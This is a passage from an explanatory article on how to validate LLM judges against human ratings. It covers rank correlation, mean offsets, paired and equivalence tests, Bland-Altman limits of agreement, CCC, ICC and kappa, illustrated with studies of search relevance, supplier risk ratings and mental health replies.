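| Y | 2, 3, 4 | 6, 5, 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Z | 3, 4, 5 | 7, 6, 5 | 4 | 6 |

The correlation r is exactly 1 across the three chatbots' means but 0 across the nine replies, because the model ranks each chatbot's replies in the reverse of the human order. The model's ratings would work well for identifying the most harmful chatbot but would be useless for deciding which reply a reviewer should read first.

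A model's ratings can also correlate well with a panel's and still rank two chatbots in the wrong order. Suppose the panel grades replies 0, 1 or 2, and the model agrees except that it gives every 1 a 2. Chatbot A has five replies that the panel grades 1, so its mean is 1.0. Chatbot B has two replies graded 0 and three graded 2, so its mean is 1.2. The model's means are 2.0 for A and 1.2 for B, which reverses the ranking, although the model never puts two replies in the wrong order and r across the ten replies is 0.79. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows theoretically that if a judge makes the same kinds of error for every system, its scores are enough to identify the correct ranking when there are two possible grades, but not always when there are three or more.

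The best evidence on the two kinds of agreement comes from research on search engines. At TREC, an annual evaluation run by NIST, people grade how relevant passages are to a query, and the organisers score each search system by the grades of the passages it returns. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) describes the two usual ways to check a model that replaces the human graders. One compares the individual grades, usually with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. The other compares the resulting rankings of systems, usually with Kendall's τ.

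Human graders agree much more on how systems rank than on individual labels. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) cites an older TREC comparison in which two independent sets of relevance labels had a κ of only 0.52, but the system rankings they produced had a τ of 0.90. A system's score averages over many passages, so disagreements about individual passages partly cancel. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) found a similar pattern for a model, with κ between 0.52 and 0.82 and τ between 0.90 and 0.93.

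Perhaps the strongest case for relying on order comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-4o graded passages from 0 to 3 for TREC 2024. The model was more lenient than the human assessors. On the 27 queries that people had graded in full, its average grade was about 1.11 and theirs was 0.81, as calculated from the paper's counts. The retrieval systems still ranked very similarly under the two sets of grades, with a τ of 0.89, and the researchers concluded that the model's grades could replace human ones for ranking systems.

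Other studies show that such a result is not guaranteed. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, preregistered the prediction that judges would disagree with people on single items but rank systems similarly to people. Five judges compared answers from nine chatbots in 4,000 cases where a user had already voted for the better answer. Agreement on single cases was low, as predicted, with a median κ of 0.22. But τ ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the median of 0.67 fell short of their threshold of 0.8. The study covered only nine chatbots, and its votes recorded preference rather than risk. In Balog and colleagues' own experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed moderately with people on whether passages were relevant, with a κ of 0.46 and 0.36 on two data sets, yet τ over all systems was only 0.08 and 0.14. The judge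 favoured search systems built on language models, and that kind of bias does not cancel out.

Different validation tests can also lead to different choices of judge. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that the judges that looked best on single items were often not the best at ranking systems. A validation study therefore needs to test the kind of ranking its users will rely on.

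### When the best systems are close together

A high correlation across all systems may hide ranking errors among the best ones, where comparisons matter most. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) re-examined the TREC result of 0.89. Among the 20 best systems by human grades, τ was only 0.51, which means the model put about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. The system the model ranked first came fifth under human grading. The overall figure was higher because it included weak systems, which are easy to tell from strong ones.

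Because the best systems have similar scores, the lower τ does not prove that the model grades their results less accurately. People graded only 27 queries, so the human ranking is noisy too. But a researcher who wants to show that a new system beats the best existing ones has to make these close comparisons.

Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, found the same weakness in five years of TREC data. With one common measure of search quality, τ ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, but a version that gives more weight to errors near the top ranged from 0.49 to 0.72. Some systems moved by more than 40 places. But the people and the model graded different queries, so not all of this disagreement comes from the model's judgment.

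Khan and Hadfield-Menell's rankings of 13 models were stable at the top and bottom. Gemma-2 was always among the three safest, and two models whose developers had removed their tendency to refuse were always among the four least safe. The middle of the rankings was much less stable, and one model adapted for finance ranged over nine positions depending on the requests and the scorer.

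## The view that the average gap must be measured and tested

A company that refuses network access to any supplier rated 5 or above needs accurate ratings as well as the correct ranking. If its model rates every supplier two points lower than people would, a supplier that people would rate 6 gets a 4 and is granted access. Researchers considering such uses want a validation study to report the average difference between model and human ratings and to test whether chance could explain it.

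*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) argues that researchers should check LLM judges on the size of effects and not only on ranking. The study measured how much a language model improved the output of a decompiler, which turns a compiled program back into readable code. The scores of an LLM judge and a human rater had a rank correlation of 0.77, and both preferred the improved code in at least 18 of 20 pairs. But the average improvement was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores as in the person's. The comparison used only one human rater and 20 pairs, though the judge's scores showed the larger improvement in 17 of them.

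### The paired t-test on the 18 scenarios

The test starts from the differences dᵢ = mᵢ − hᵢ, one for each item. After that it no longer uses the ratings themselves. These are the steps for the average of the five models in the cybersecurity study:

| Step | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean offset | d̄ = Σdᵢ / n | −29.82 / 18 = −1.66 |
| Standard deviation of the differences | s = √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1)] | √(4.89 / 17) = 0.54 |
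| Standard error | SE = s / √n | 0.536 / √18 = 0.126 |
| t statistic | t = d̄ / SE | −13.1 |
| 95% confidence interval | d̄ ± 2.11 × SE | −1.92 to −1.39 |

Here s measures how much the gap varies from one scenario to the next, and the standard error is for the average of the 18 gaps. The t statistic is the offset divided by this standard error. The multiplier 2.11 comes from the t distribution for 18 items and is slightly larger than the familiar 1.96 because s is estimated from only 18 gaps.

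If the true average gap were zero, t would lie between −2.11 and 2.11 in 95% of studies of this size, and a value of −13.1 would be practically impossible by chance. Pinto and colleagues report t = 12.94 and a p-value of about 3 in 10 billion, which is the probability of a t at least that far from zero if there were no true gap. Their t is positive because they subtract in the opposite order, and the small difference in size probably comes from rounding in the printed ratings. The confidence interval is more useful than t or the p-value because it is in points. An average gap between about 1.4 and 1.9 points would fit these data.

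The test assumes that the differences are roughly normally distributed and that the difference on one scenario doesn't influence the difference on another. The first assumption hardly matters here because all 18 differences are negative. If either sign were equally likely, all 18 would have the same sign by chance in about one in 131,000 studies. The second assumption is more doubtful. The same people rated all 18 answers, which came from one imaginary company, so an early impression of that company may have affected their later ratings.

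### Why pairing matters

A simpler, unpaired test would compare the models' average of 1.94 with the panel's average of 3.60, as if the two had rated different scenarios. The offset would still be −1.66, but its uncertainty would be much larger, because the test would count differences in risk between scenarios as noise. A paired test subtracts most of that variation, because a risky scenario tends to raise both ratings.

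As shown earlier, the variance of the differences is sₘ² + sₕ² − 2·r·sₘ·sₕ, and an unpaired test leaves out the last term. With n − 1 as the divisor, the standard deviations are 0.90 for the models' average and 0.62 for the panel, so the unpaired standard error is √[(0.90² + 0.62²) / 18] ≈ 0.26, twice the paired standard error. The t statistic shrinks to about −6.4, and the confidence interval widens to roughly −2.2 to −1.1. It would take about 75 unpaired scenarios to match the precision of 18 paired ones.

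Pairing adds a term containing the correlation r to the variance of the differences between model and human ratings. A higher r makes this variance smaller, so a constant gap is easier to detect. Correlation cannot reveal such a gap, but it affects how precisely a paired study can measure it, which is a good reason to report both the correlation and the average gap.

The choice of test does not matter in practice for the supplier scenarios, because the offset is overwhelming with either test. A different test would have changed the conclusion of a well-known study of suicide risk.

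### Replies to people with suicidal thoughts

McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025), in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, tested three models from mid-2024 on the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory (SIRI-2), an exercise for training mental health professionals. It contains 24 remarks by imaginary patients, each with two possible replies from a clinician. In one remark, the patient says that nobody cares whether they live or die. One reply reflects back how isolated the patient seems, and the other asks why the patient thinks so. The rater scores each of the 48 replies from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate).

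The human ratings came from a panel of expert suicidologists whom the inventory's developers had recruited in the 1990s. Three researchers each gave every item to every model from a separate account, with only the inventory's original instructions, and the team averaged the three results. The researchers expected the models to differ from the experts, but not in a consistent direction.

| Model | r with the experts | Mean offset | 95% interval | Replies rated above the experts |
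|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.93 | +0.87 | 0.61 to 1.12 | 40 of 48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | +0.61 | 0.41 to 0.81 | 39 of 48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.81 | +0.73 | 0.35 to 1.11 | 36 of 48 |

Despite the high correlations, all three models rated the replies as more appropriate than the experts did (p < 0.001 for each), which on this scale means the models were more lenient.

McBain and colleagues estimated the offsets with a regression that accounts for which item each score belongs to, which has the same effect as pairing. This was essential because the replies range from excellent to harmful, and the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 2.22 points. An unpaired test on the published means and standard deviations gives t ≈ 1.8 for ChatGPT, 1.3 for Claude and 1.8 for Gemini. All three values are below the usual threshold of about 2, so with this test the researchers would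 have found no significant bias in any of the models.

An average can also hide where on the scale the gap is largest. Gemini's scores were less spread out than the experts', with a standard deviation of 1.73. Together with the means and the correlation, this implies that Gemini would give about −0.9 to a reply the experts scored −2.5, a gap of 1.6 points. It would give about +2.2 to a reply they scored +2.5, slightly less than the experts did. The average gap of 0.73 therefore understates Gemini's leniency towards the worst replies, where leniency does the most harm. For ChatGPT, the same calculation gives nearly the same gap at both scores.

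The inventory's own score is the sum of the distances between a rater's scores and the experts', so lower is better. By that measure the models did quite well. Claude's total was 36.7, whereas counsellors in an earlier study scored 41.0 after training. ChatGPT scored 45.7, and Gemini's 54.5 was close to the score of untrained school staff. But the distances have no sign, so the total cannot distinguish errors that consistently run in one direction from errors that run in both. ChatGPT's total averages 0.95 points per reply over 48 replies. Its mean offset is 0.87, so nearly all of its disagreement with the experts was in the lenient direction. Gemini's figures are 1.14 and 0.73, which leaves more room for errors in both directions.

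These models are long out of date, and their successors do better on the inventory. MachineWisdomAI's *Benchmarking Language Models for Clinical Safety*, a public set of code and results, covers nine models up to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three versions of the prompt and 27,000 responses. Claude Opus 4 had the best (lowest) total, 19.5, or about 0.4 points per reply. A more detailed prompt lowered the average total from 50.2 to 41.0. But all nine models rated the replies that experts considered inappropriate more favourably than the experts did. Better models and prompts evidently reduced the disagreement without reversing its direction, at least up to that generation. The inventory tests only how models judge replies, and a model that judges leniently might still write good ones.

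### What the confidence interval covers

A paired t-test generalises over items, not raters. In the supplier study, the interval from −1.92 to −1.39 shows how far the average gap might move if the same panel and models rated other scenarios of the same kind, but not how far it might move with another 50 professionals.

As a rough upper limit, that second uncertainty would be greatest if all of the variation between individual professionals were personal severity, so that a strict rater was equally strict on all 18 scenarios. Averaging over scenarios would then not reduce it, and the panel's overall mean would have the same standard error as its mean for a single scenario, 0.35 points. Combining this with the 0.13 from the scenarios gives √(0.35² + 0.13²) ≈ 0.37 and an interval of roughly −2.4 to −0.9. The interval still excludes zero, but the size of the gap is much less certain. Even this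 wider interval treats the 50 volunteers as a random sample of professionals, which they were not.

The scenarios aren't a random sample either. A set with more alarming answers might give a different offset, since the models could hardly rate the risk of a supplier with no security far lower than the panel did without failing the preliminary test.

A common mistake is to treat every rating as an independent observation. The five models produced 90 ratings of the 18 scenarios, and a t-test on all 90 differences would have a standard error of about 0.09 instead of 0.13. But the five differences for each scenario use the same panel average, so they partly repeat the same information. Running the models more often would reduce the standard error further without adding any evidence about new scenarios.

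### A significant offset can be small

Since SE = s / √n, the t statistic for a given offset grows with the square root of the number of items. With 1,800 supplier scenarios and the same scatter, an offset of 0.03 points would be statistically significant, though too small to matter on a ten-point scale.

*Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* (Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom, 2026) reports a milder version of this problem. Three models and 14 researchers at a children's hospital scored 160 conference abstracts on seven criteria, each from 1 to 5. Two of the researchers read each abstract, and the study compared their average score with each model's. ChatGPT-5 scored the abstracts 0.24 points higher than the researchers did (p < 0.0001). Liu and colleagues called this offset significant but small. It is about 6% of the scale's range. With 160 items, an offset of only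 0.10 would also have been significant.

Whether 0.24 is small depends on how the ratings are used, not on the p-value. It would not matter much in written feedback to authors, but it could move a fair number of abstracts across a cut-off for acceptance if many lay close to it.

The offset also changed with the procedure. When Liu and colleagues sent the models the abstracts in batches of ten instead of one at a time, the scores were lower and agreed better with people's. A published offset therefore applies to a particular prompt and procedure, and a company that changes either should measure it again.

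Nor should anyone use t or p to compare models. The five separate models in the supplier study all differ significantly from the full panel:

| Model | Mean offset | SD of the differences | t as published | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −2.10 | 0.69 | 12.71 | −2.45 to −1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.91 | 0.84 | 9.59 | −2.32 to −1.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −1.87 | 0.67 | 11.69 | −2.20 to −1.53 |
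| Llama 4 Scout | −1.73 | 0.41 | 17.59 | −1.94 to −1.53 |
| ChatGPT 5 | −0.68 | 0.58 | 4.91 | −0.97 to −0.39 |

Three models have larger offsets than Llama, but Llama has by far the largest t because its gap varies less from one scenario to the next. A steady gap is arguably an advantage for a company, since it is easier to allow for than an erratic one, so the highest t does not mark the worst model.

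### A non-significant offset is not agreement

Pinto and colleagues repeated the tests for the 18 less experienced professionals. They write that all the p-values were below 0.001, but their table shows an exception for ChatGPT, which had an offset of −0.20 (t = 1.02, p = 0.32).

ChatGPT did not rate risk as junior professionals do, although its average offset from them was small. Its correlation with them was only 0.52, and the individual differences ranged from −2.23 for the hardware inventory to +1.21 for vulnerability management. Seven were positive and eleven negative, and their absolute values averaged 0.69 points, more than three times the offset. ChatGPT rated the five scenarios it considered riskiest higher than this group did, and most of the others lower. These opposite errors cancel in the mean, so a t-test of the mean difference cannot detect them.

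The test was also not very sensitive. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.83, so the standard error is 0.20, and an offset had to be at least 0.41 points to be significant. The 95% interval for the average difference runs from −0.62 to 0.21, so the data are compatible with no offset and also with ChatGPT rating risk more than half a point too low.

The same difficulty arises when researchers check whether a judge favours some systems over others. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an LLM judge scored work that people had produced with the help of chatbots, and three human raters scored a sample of it. The judge's scores were higher than the human ones by 0.33 points for work done with GPT models and by 0.15 for work done with Claude models. The difference of 0.18 was not significant (p = 0.07). That p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.37, so a bias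 twice as large as the estimate would fit the data about as well as no bias, and the result is very weak grounds for treating the judge as impartial.

### Testing for equivalence

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) write in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that researchers still very often report a non-significant result as "no difference". Such a result can mean that no meaningful difference exists, or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect one. Tomek et al. recommend an equivalence test to distinguish these cases. The researcher chooses a margin Δ, the smallest offset that would matter in practice, and assumes that the true offset is at least that large in either direction unless the data rule it out.

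The usual procedure consists of two one-sided t-tests, abbreviated TOST:

t₁ = (d̄ + Δ) / SE and t₂ = (d̄ − Δ) / SE

A large positive t₁ rules out an offset of −Δ or lower, and a large negative t₂ rules out one of +Δ or higher. The model passes only if both tests are significant at the 5% level, which for 18 items means t₁ above 1.74 and t₂ below −1.74. Equivalently, and more easily, we can check whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the offset lies between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% at its own end.

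For ChatGPT and the less experienced professionals, the 90% interval is −0.20 ± 1.74 × 0.197, or about −0.54 to 0.14. With a margin of one point, t₁ is 4.1 and t₂ is −6.1, so ChatGPT passes easily. With a margin of half a point, t₂ is −3.6 but t₁ is only 1.5, so ChatGPT fails because an offset of −0.5 can't be ruled out.

The verdict also changes with the panel:

| ChatGPT compared with | Mean offset | t as published | 90% interval | Within ±0.5? | Within ±1? |
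|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced professionals | −0.20 | 1.02 | −0.54 to 0.14 | No | Yes |
| All 50 professionals | −0.68 | 4.91 | −0.92 to −0.44 | No | Yes |
| Senior and expert professionals | −0.95 | 7.96 | −1.16 to −0.74 | No | No |

ChatGPT's ratings differ significantly from those of the full panel of people but are also equivalent to them within one point. These results are consistent because the average gap is almost certainly not zero but almost certainly smaller than one point. The other four models fail the one-point test because their intervals lie entirely below −1.

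The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, a standard introduction to the method, advises researchers to base the margin on the smallest effect they would care about and to set it before seeing the data. Otherwise they can look at the interval first and choose a margin just wide enough to contain it. For ChatGPT and the less experienced group, any margin above 0.54 would be wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports margins calculated from the data in this way, but calls them exclusion bounds, meaning that they rule out larger effects but do not establish equivalence. It treats one of its results as inconclusive because the bound was too wide to be useful in practice.

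Studies that fix a margin justify it in different ways. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) asked people to compare pairs of texts that were meant to be equally good, on a five-point scale where 3 stood for no difference. The average ratings were within 0.06 of 3, and ordinary t-tests found no significant difference. The researchers then used TOST to show that the averages lay within a margin of 0.30 fixed beforehand. With 250 pairs, the study was large enough to pass this strict test. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and less than the typical difference between human annotators. The paper also reports results for margins of 5 and 7 points, so readers who disagree with its choice can use a wider margin.

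Another approach bases the margin on human disagreement. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) replaces one human annotator at a time with a model and tests whether the group's agreement changes by more than it naturally varies among people. The same idea could apply to offsets. The senior professionals rated the suppliers 0.75 points higher than their less experienced colleagues did, so one might tolerate a gap of up to 0.75 points from a model. ChatGPT would pass against the less experienced group and fail against the full panel. This margin is less arbitrary than a round number, but it makes the test easier to pass when people disagree more with one another, even though a company whose analysts can't agree on what counts as risky may need a stricter check on its model.

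Sometimes only one direction matters. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which also measures how agreement changes when a model replaces a person, uses a non-inferiority test by default, so a model can fail for lowering agreement by more than the margin but not for raising it. A two-sided version also fails models that raise agreement too much, for uses where the labels should reflect how much people really vary. For risk ratings, a company might worry only about a model that rates risk too low, so the test for −Δ would be enough. ChatGPT would still fail that test against the less experienced group with a margin of half a point, because its interval extends past −Δ.

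A margin that seems harmless for one rating can become important when ratings are added up. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* makes a similar point about small effects that accumulate over repeated steps. If a company added a supplier's 18 ratings into a total out of 180, an average offset of half a point would become nine points.

Even a strict equivalence test constrains only the average. In the study of conference abstracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an offset of −0.02 (p = 0.58), and the published figures imply a 90% interval of about −0.10 to 0.05. Claude would therefore pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.15 points, much stricter than any of those above. Yet its scores for single abstracts differed from the human average by as much as a point in either direction, and its intraclass correlation with the reviewers was 0.55 (1 is perfect agreement). Part of that scatter comes from the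 reviewers, who agreed only moderately with one another. Scores that are too high and too low can cancel out in the average, but that does not help an author whose abstract Claude scored a point too low.

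## The view that agreement must hold item by item

A company deciding whether to admit a particular supplier needs to know how far the model's rating of that supplier may be from the rating people would give. Neither a high correlation nor a small average gap shows this, because both describe the whole set of ratings. In their 1986 paper criticising correlation, Bland and Altman also proposed a replacement that starts from the disagreement on a single case.

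### How far apart two readings may be

Doctors often cannot measure a quantity directly, so they compare a new instrument with an established one, and neither is exactly right. Bland and Altman's practical criterion is that either instrument can replace the other if the two never differ by enough to affect a patient's treatment. In their short retrospective, *Assessing agreement between methods of measurement*, they write that the question was how closely two methods agree, not whether they do.

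Their lung meters show why the correlation and the offset together are not enough. The two meters' readings had a correlation of 0.94, and the large meter read only 2.1 litres a minute lower than the small one on average (95% confidence interval −22.0 to 17.8), so a paired t-test would have found no bias. But the average was small because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. One person scored 178 on the large meter and 259 on the small one, while another scored 423 and 350.

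To describe such errors, Bland and Altman took the standard deviation s of the differences, which was 38.8. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of their mean:

limits of agreement = d̄ ± 1.96 × s

Bland and Altman rounded 1.96 to 2, which gave limits of −79.7 and 75.5 litres a minute. The average reading was about 450, and they considered differences this large unacceptable for clinical use.

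Bland and Altman also gave an example in which the offset was statistically significant but the agreement was good. Two devices for measuring oxygen in the blood differed by 0.42 percentage points on average, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.70. The limits of agreement were −2.0 and 2.8 points, which Bland and Altman thought narrow enough for one device to replace the other.

In the supplier study by Pinto and colleagues, the models' average rating is 1.657 points below the panel's, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.536. The limits of agreement (models minus panel) are therefore −2.71 and −0.61. All but one of the 18 differences fall within them; the exception is awareness training, at −0.28. If the models rate a similar supplier 2 on some control, the panel would probably rate it between 2.6 and 4.7.

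Limits of agreement estimated from so few items are imprecise. Bland and Altman give the standard error of each limit as about √(3s²/n), which is 0.22 here, so the upper limit could plausibly be anywhere from −1.1 to −0.1.

Limits of agreement are also stricter than the equivalence test on the average gap. ChatGPT passed that test against the full panel with an equivalence margin of one point, but its limits of agreement are −1.82 and 0.47, so it may rate a single scenario almost two points below the panel's rating.

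Averaging ratings narrows the limits of agreement. Bland and Altman warned that when each method's reading is the mean of several measurements, the offset is unaffected, but the standard deviation of the differences is too small for anyone who will use single measurements. The panel's ratings are means of 50 people, and individual ratings of a scenario had a standard deviation of about 2.44. The difference between the models' average and one professional's rating has a standard deviation of about √(0.536² + 2.44²) ≈ 2.5, which gives limits of roughly −6.6 and 3.2. The difference cannot reach the upper limit in 16 of the 18 scenarios, because the models' rating is below 3.2 and nobody can rate below 0. The differences are clearly not normally distributed, but the lower limit still gives an idea of how far a single professional might disagree with the models.

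### Plotting differences against averages

Bland and Altman recommended plotting one point per item. The horizontal position is the average of the two ratings, (mᵢ + hᵢ) / 2, and the vertical position is their difference, mᵢ − hᵢ. Three horizontal lines mark the mean offset and the two limits. The models rated the software inventory 4.26 and the panel rated it 5.5, so its point would be at 4.88 on the horizontal axis and −1.24 on the vertical axis.

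If all the points lie on one side of zero, there is an offset. Their vertical spread shows the scatter, and a slope means the gap changes with the level of risk. All 18 supplier scenarios lie below zero, and the points rise somewhat towards the right. An ordinary scatter diagram of one rating against the other contains the same information, but its points usually cluster around a diagonal line, which makes the differences hard to see.

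If the human rating is on the horizontal axis, chance errors alone can produce a downward slope, because the human rating is also part of the difference (model minus human). When the panel happens to rate an item too high, the point moves right and down at once. Using the average of the two ratings largely avoids this problem, though the human rating may seem the more natural choice because people are the standard.

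Altman and Bland regard the plot as support for the limits of agreement, not as the method itself. The plot helps to check the assumptions that the differences are roughly normal and that their mean and spread don't depend on the size of the measurement. If the spread grows with the measurement, a single pair of limits will be too wide for small values and too narrow for large ones.

### Coefficients that count the offset

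Many researchers prefer a single number between −1 and 1 that they can compare across studies. The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which the statistician Lawrence Lin introduced in 1989, is such a number:

CCC = 2·cov(h, m) / [sₕ² + sₘ² + (m̄ − h̄)²]

The offset appears squared in the denominator, so a larger gap lowers the coefficient. The CCC equals 1 only if every pair of ratings is identical. Vallejos (2026), in *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables*, also writes it as a product:

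CCC = r × C, where C = 2 / (v + 1/v + u²)

Here v is the ratio of the two standard deviations, sₘ / sₕ, and u is the offset divided by √(sₘ × sₕ). The factor C is 1 if the raters have the same mean and standard deviation, and less than 1 otherwise.

For the 18 scenarios, the covariance is 0.429, the variances are 0.361 for the panel and 0.769 for the models, and the squared offset is 2.745. The CCC is therefore 0.858 / 3.875 ≈ 0.22. These figures use n as the divisor; with n − 1, the CCC is 0.23. The factor C is 0.27, and almost all of the reduction comes from the offset. If the models' mean matched the panel's, the CCC would be 0.76.

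AI evaluations have recently begun to use the CCC. *EvalResearchBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build their own evaluations, uses the CCC multiplied by 100 as its main score and measures ordering separately. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) instead ranks methods by Pearson's r and treats the CCC as a qualification. The choice matters in that study because, on one set of personality scores, the rankings from the two coefficients had a Kendall's τ of 0.

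The intraclass correlation (ICC) is older and more common. It divides the variation in the ratings among items, raters and a remainder. With n items and k raters, the calculation uses three mean squares. MSI is k times the variance of the items' average ratings, and MSR is n times the variance of the raters' means. MSE measures what remains, and with two raters it is half the variance of their differences. The two main forms for a single rater are:

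consistency ICC = (MSI − MSE) / [MSI + (k − 1)·MSE]

absolute-agreement ICC = (MSI − MSE) / [MSI + (k − 1)·MSE + k·(MSR − MSE)/n]

Only the absolute-agreement form contains MSR, which grows with the gap between the raters' means. For the models' average and the panel, MSI is 1.053, MSE is 0.144 and MSR is 24.70:

| Form | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | (1.053 − 0.144) / (1.053 + 0.144) | 0.76 |
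| Absolute agreement | 0.909 / [1.197 + 2 × (24.70 − 0.14) / 18] | 0.23 |

The consistency form is slightly lower than r (0.81) because a difference in spread lowers it, though a shift does not. The absolute-agreement form is almost the same as the CCC. By a common rule of thumb, an ICC above 0.75 is good and one below 0.5 is poor, so the same 18 pairs show good or poor reliability depending on the form. If a study reports "the ICC" without naming the form, readers can't tell whether it accounts for an offset. *ADAPTS* (2026), in which language models rate the severity of psychiatric symptoms, adds the ICC because correlations are insensitive to systematic bias, but that reason supports only the absolute-agreement form.

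### Agreement between categories

If raters choose among categories, such as low, medium and high risk, the simplest measure is the share of items they put in the same category. Some of these matches would occur by chance, especially if most items fall into one category. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of matches. Pₑ is the share to expect if each rater used the categories as often as they did but independently of the other. In this invented example, a panel and a model sort 100 suppliers:

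| Panel's category | Model: low | Model: medium | Model: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Medium | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| High | 0 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 35 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 65 suppliers, so Pₒ is 0.65. The agreement expected by chance is 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.335, which makes κ = 0.315 / 0.665 ≈ 0.47.

Ordinary kappa treats rating a high-risk supplier "medium" as just as wrong as rating it "low". Weighted kappa counts larger errors more heavily, usually by the square of the number of categories between the two ratings:

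weighted κ = 1 − (observed average penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

In the example, 35 suppliers are off by one category, so the observed average disagreement is 0.35. The average expected by chance is 1.25, so weighted κ is 1 − 0.35 / 1.25 = 0.72. If the categories are numbered 1, 2 and 3, weighted κ is exactly the CCC of those numbers, and r is 0.80. The model rated risk too low in all 35 errors, but none of these coefficients shows that.

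The choice between unweighted and weighted κ can change how reliable a judge appears. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared a judge with five experts on a five-level score. The judge and the experts agreed exactly on only 66.7% of the examples, but weighted κ was 0.84 because 98.5% of the judge's scores were within one level of the experts' scores.

Even weighted kappa can hide the worst errors. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into three classes of heart risk. Their weighted kappa with the reference answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, with a pooled value of 0.52. Five of eleven language models matched or exceeded that pooled value. But several of the models' answers were wrong by two classes, an error no clinician made.

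### Three studies of LLM judges

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 models and three people score 1,994 answers to questions about documents and other texts. They scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with the correct one. A model first had to reach a correlation of at least 0.80 with the people's average score, and 36 did. The researchers then calculated κ between each of these models and each person. They counted a model as human-like if its average κ was within one standard deviation of the average among the people, which was 0.801. Twenty-three models were human-like, and four more agreed with people better than people agreed with one another, so 27 passed both steps.

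Han and colleagues justify the second step with an imaginary judge that scores everything 0.3 points too low and, by their account, has a correlation of 0.95 but a κ of only 0.45. Their data support the argument less well. The nine judges that failed on κ were the nine with the lowest correlations among the 36, so raising the correlation threshold to 0.825 would have selected the same 27. None of the judges seems to have combined a very high correlation with a large offset, a combination that may be rarer when there are only three possible scores and a correct answer to compare with. The standard deviation in the second step also comes from just three pairs of people, which makes it a weak basis for deciding which judges are human-like.

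The rating scale can affect agreement. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models each rate 150 items from six benchmarks three times, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. They measured agreement with the absolute-agreement ICC rather than Pearson's r, which an earlier comparison of scales had used. Between the people's average and the models' average, the ICC was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. These differences are modest, and on one benchmark the 0–10 scale did best. Pinto and colleagues used 0–10 for the suppliers, but a loss of 0.05 in the ICC is far too small to explain a value of 0.23.

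The largest of the three studies concerns replies to people seeking mental health support. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, took 1,000 conversations, each with one human reply and nine from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges rated every reply from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The researchers excluded ratings that a judge gave to its own model family. Of the 28 combinations of judge and quality, 26 had a positive offset, so the judges were nearly always more generous than the experts. These are some of the results for GPT-4o:

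| Quality | Consistency ICC | Absolute-agreement ICC | Mean offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 | 0.48 | +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 | 0.68 | +0.46 |
| Empathy | 0.84 | 0.29 | +0.82 |
| Safety | 0.48 | 0.28 | +0.22 |

On empathy, GPT-4o ordered the systems much as the experts did but scored them almost a point higher. The consistency ICC alone would not show the difference in scores. The agreement in ordering is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.89.

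Badawi and colleagues calculated these ICCs from averages rather than individual replies. To reduce noise, they averaged each system's scores over the 1,000 conversations, then compared nine averages per judge. Agreement on single replies was much weaker. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best absolute agreement in the study, on informativeness, with an ICC of 0.915 and an offset of only −0.10. Its mean squared error was 0.83, which by its size must refer to single replies. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 for the differences and limits of agreement of roughly −1.9 and 1.7, on a scale that spans four points. Like the lung meters, this judge has excellent coefficients and almost no offset, but it may still be nearly two points off on a single reply.

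### The coefficients depend on the range of items

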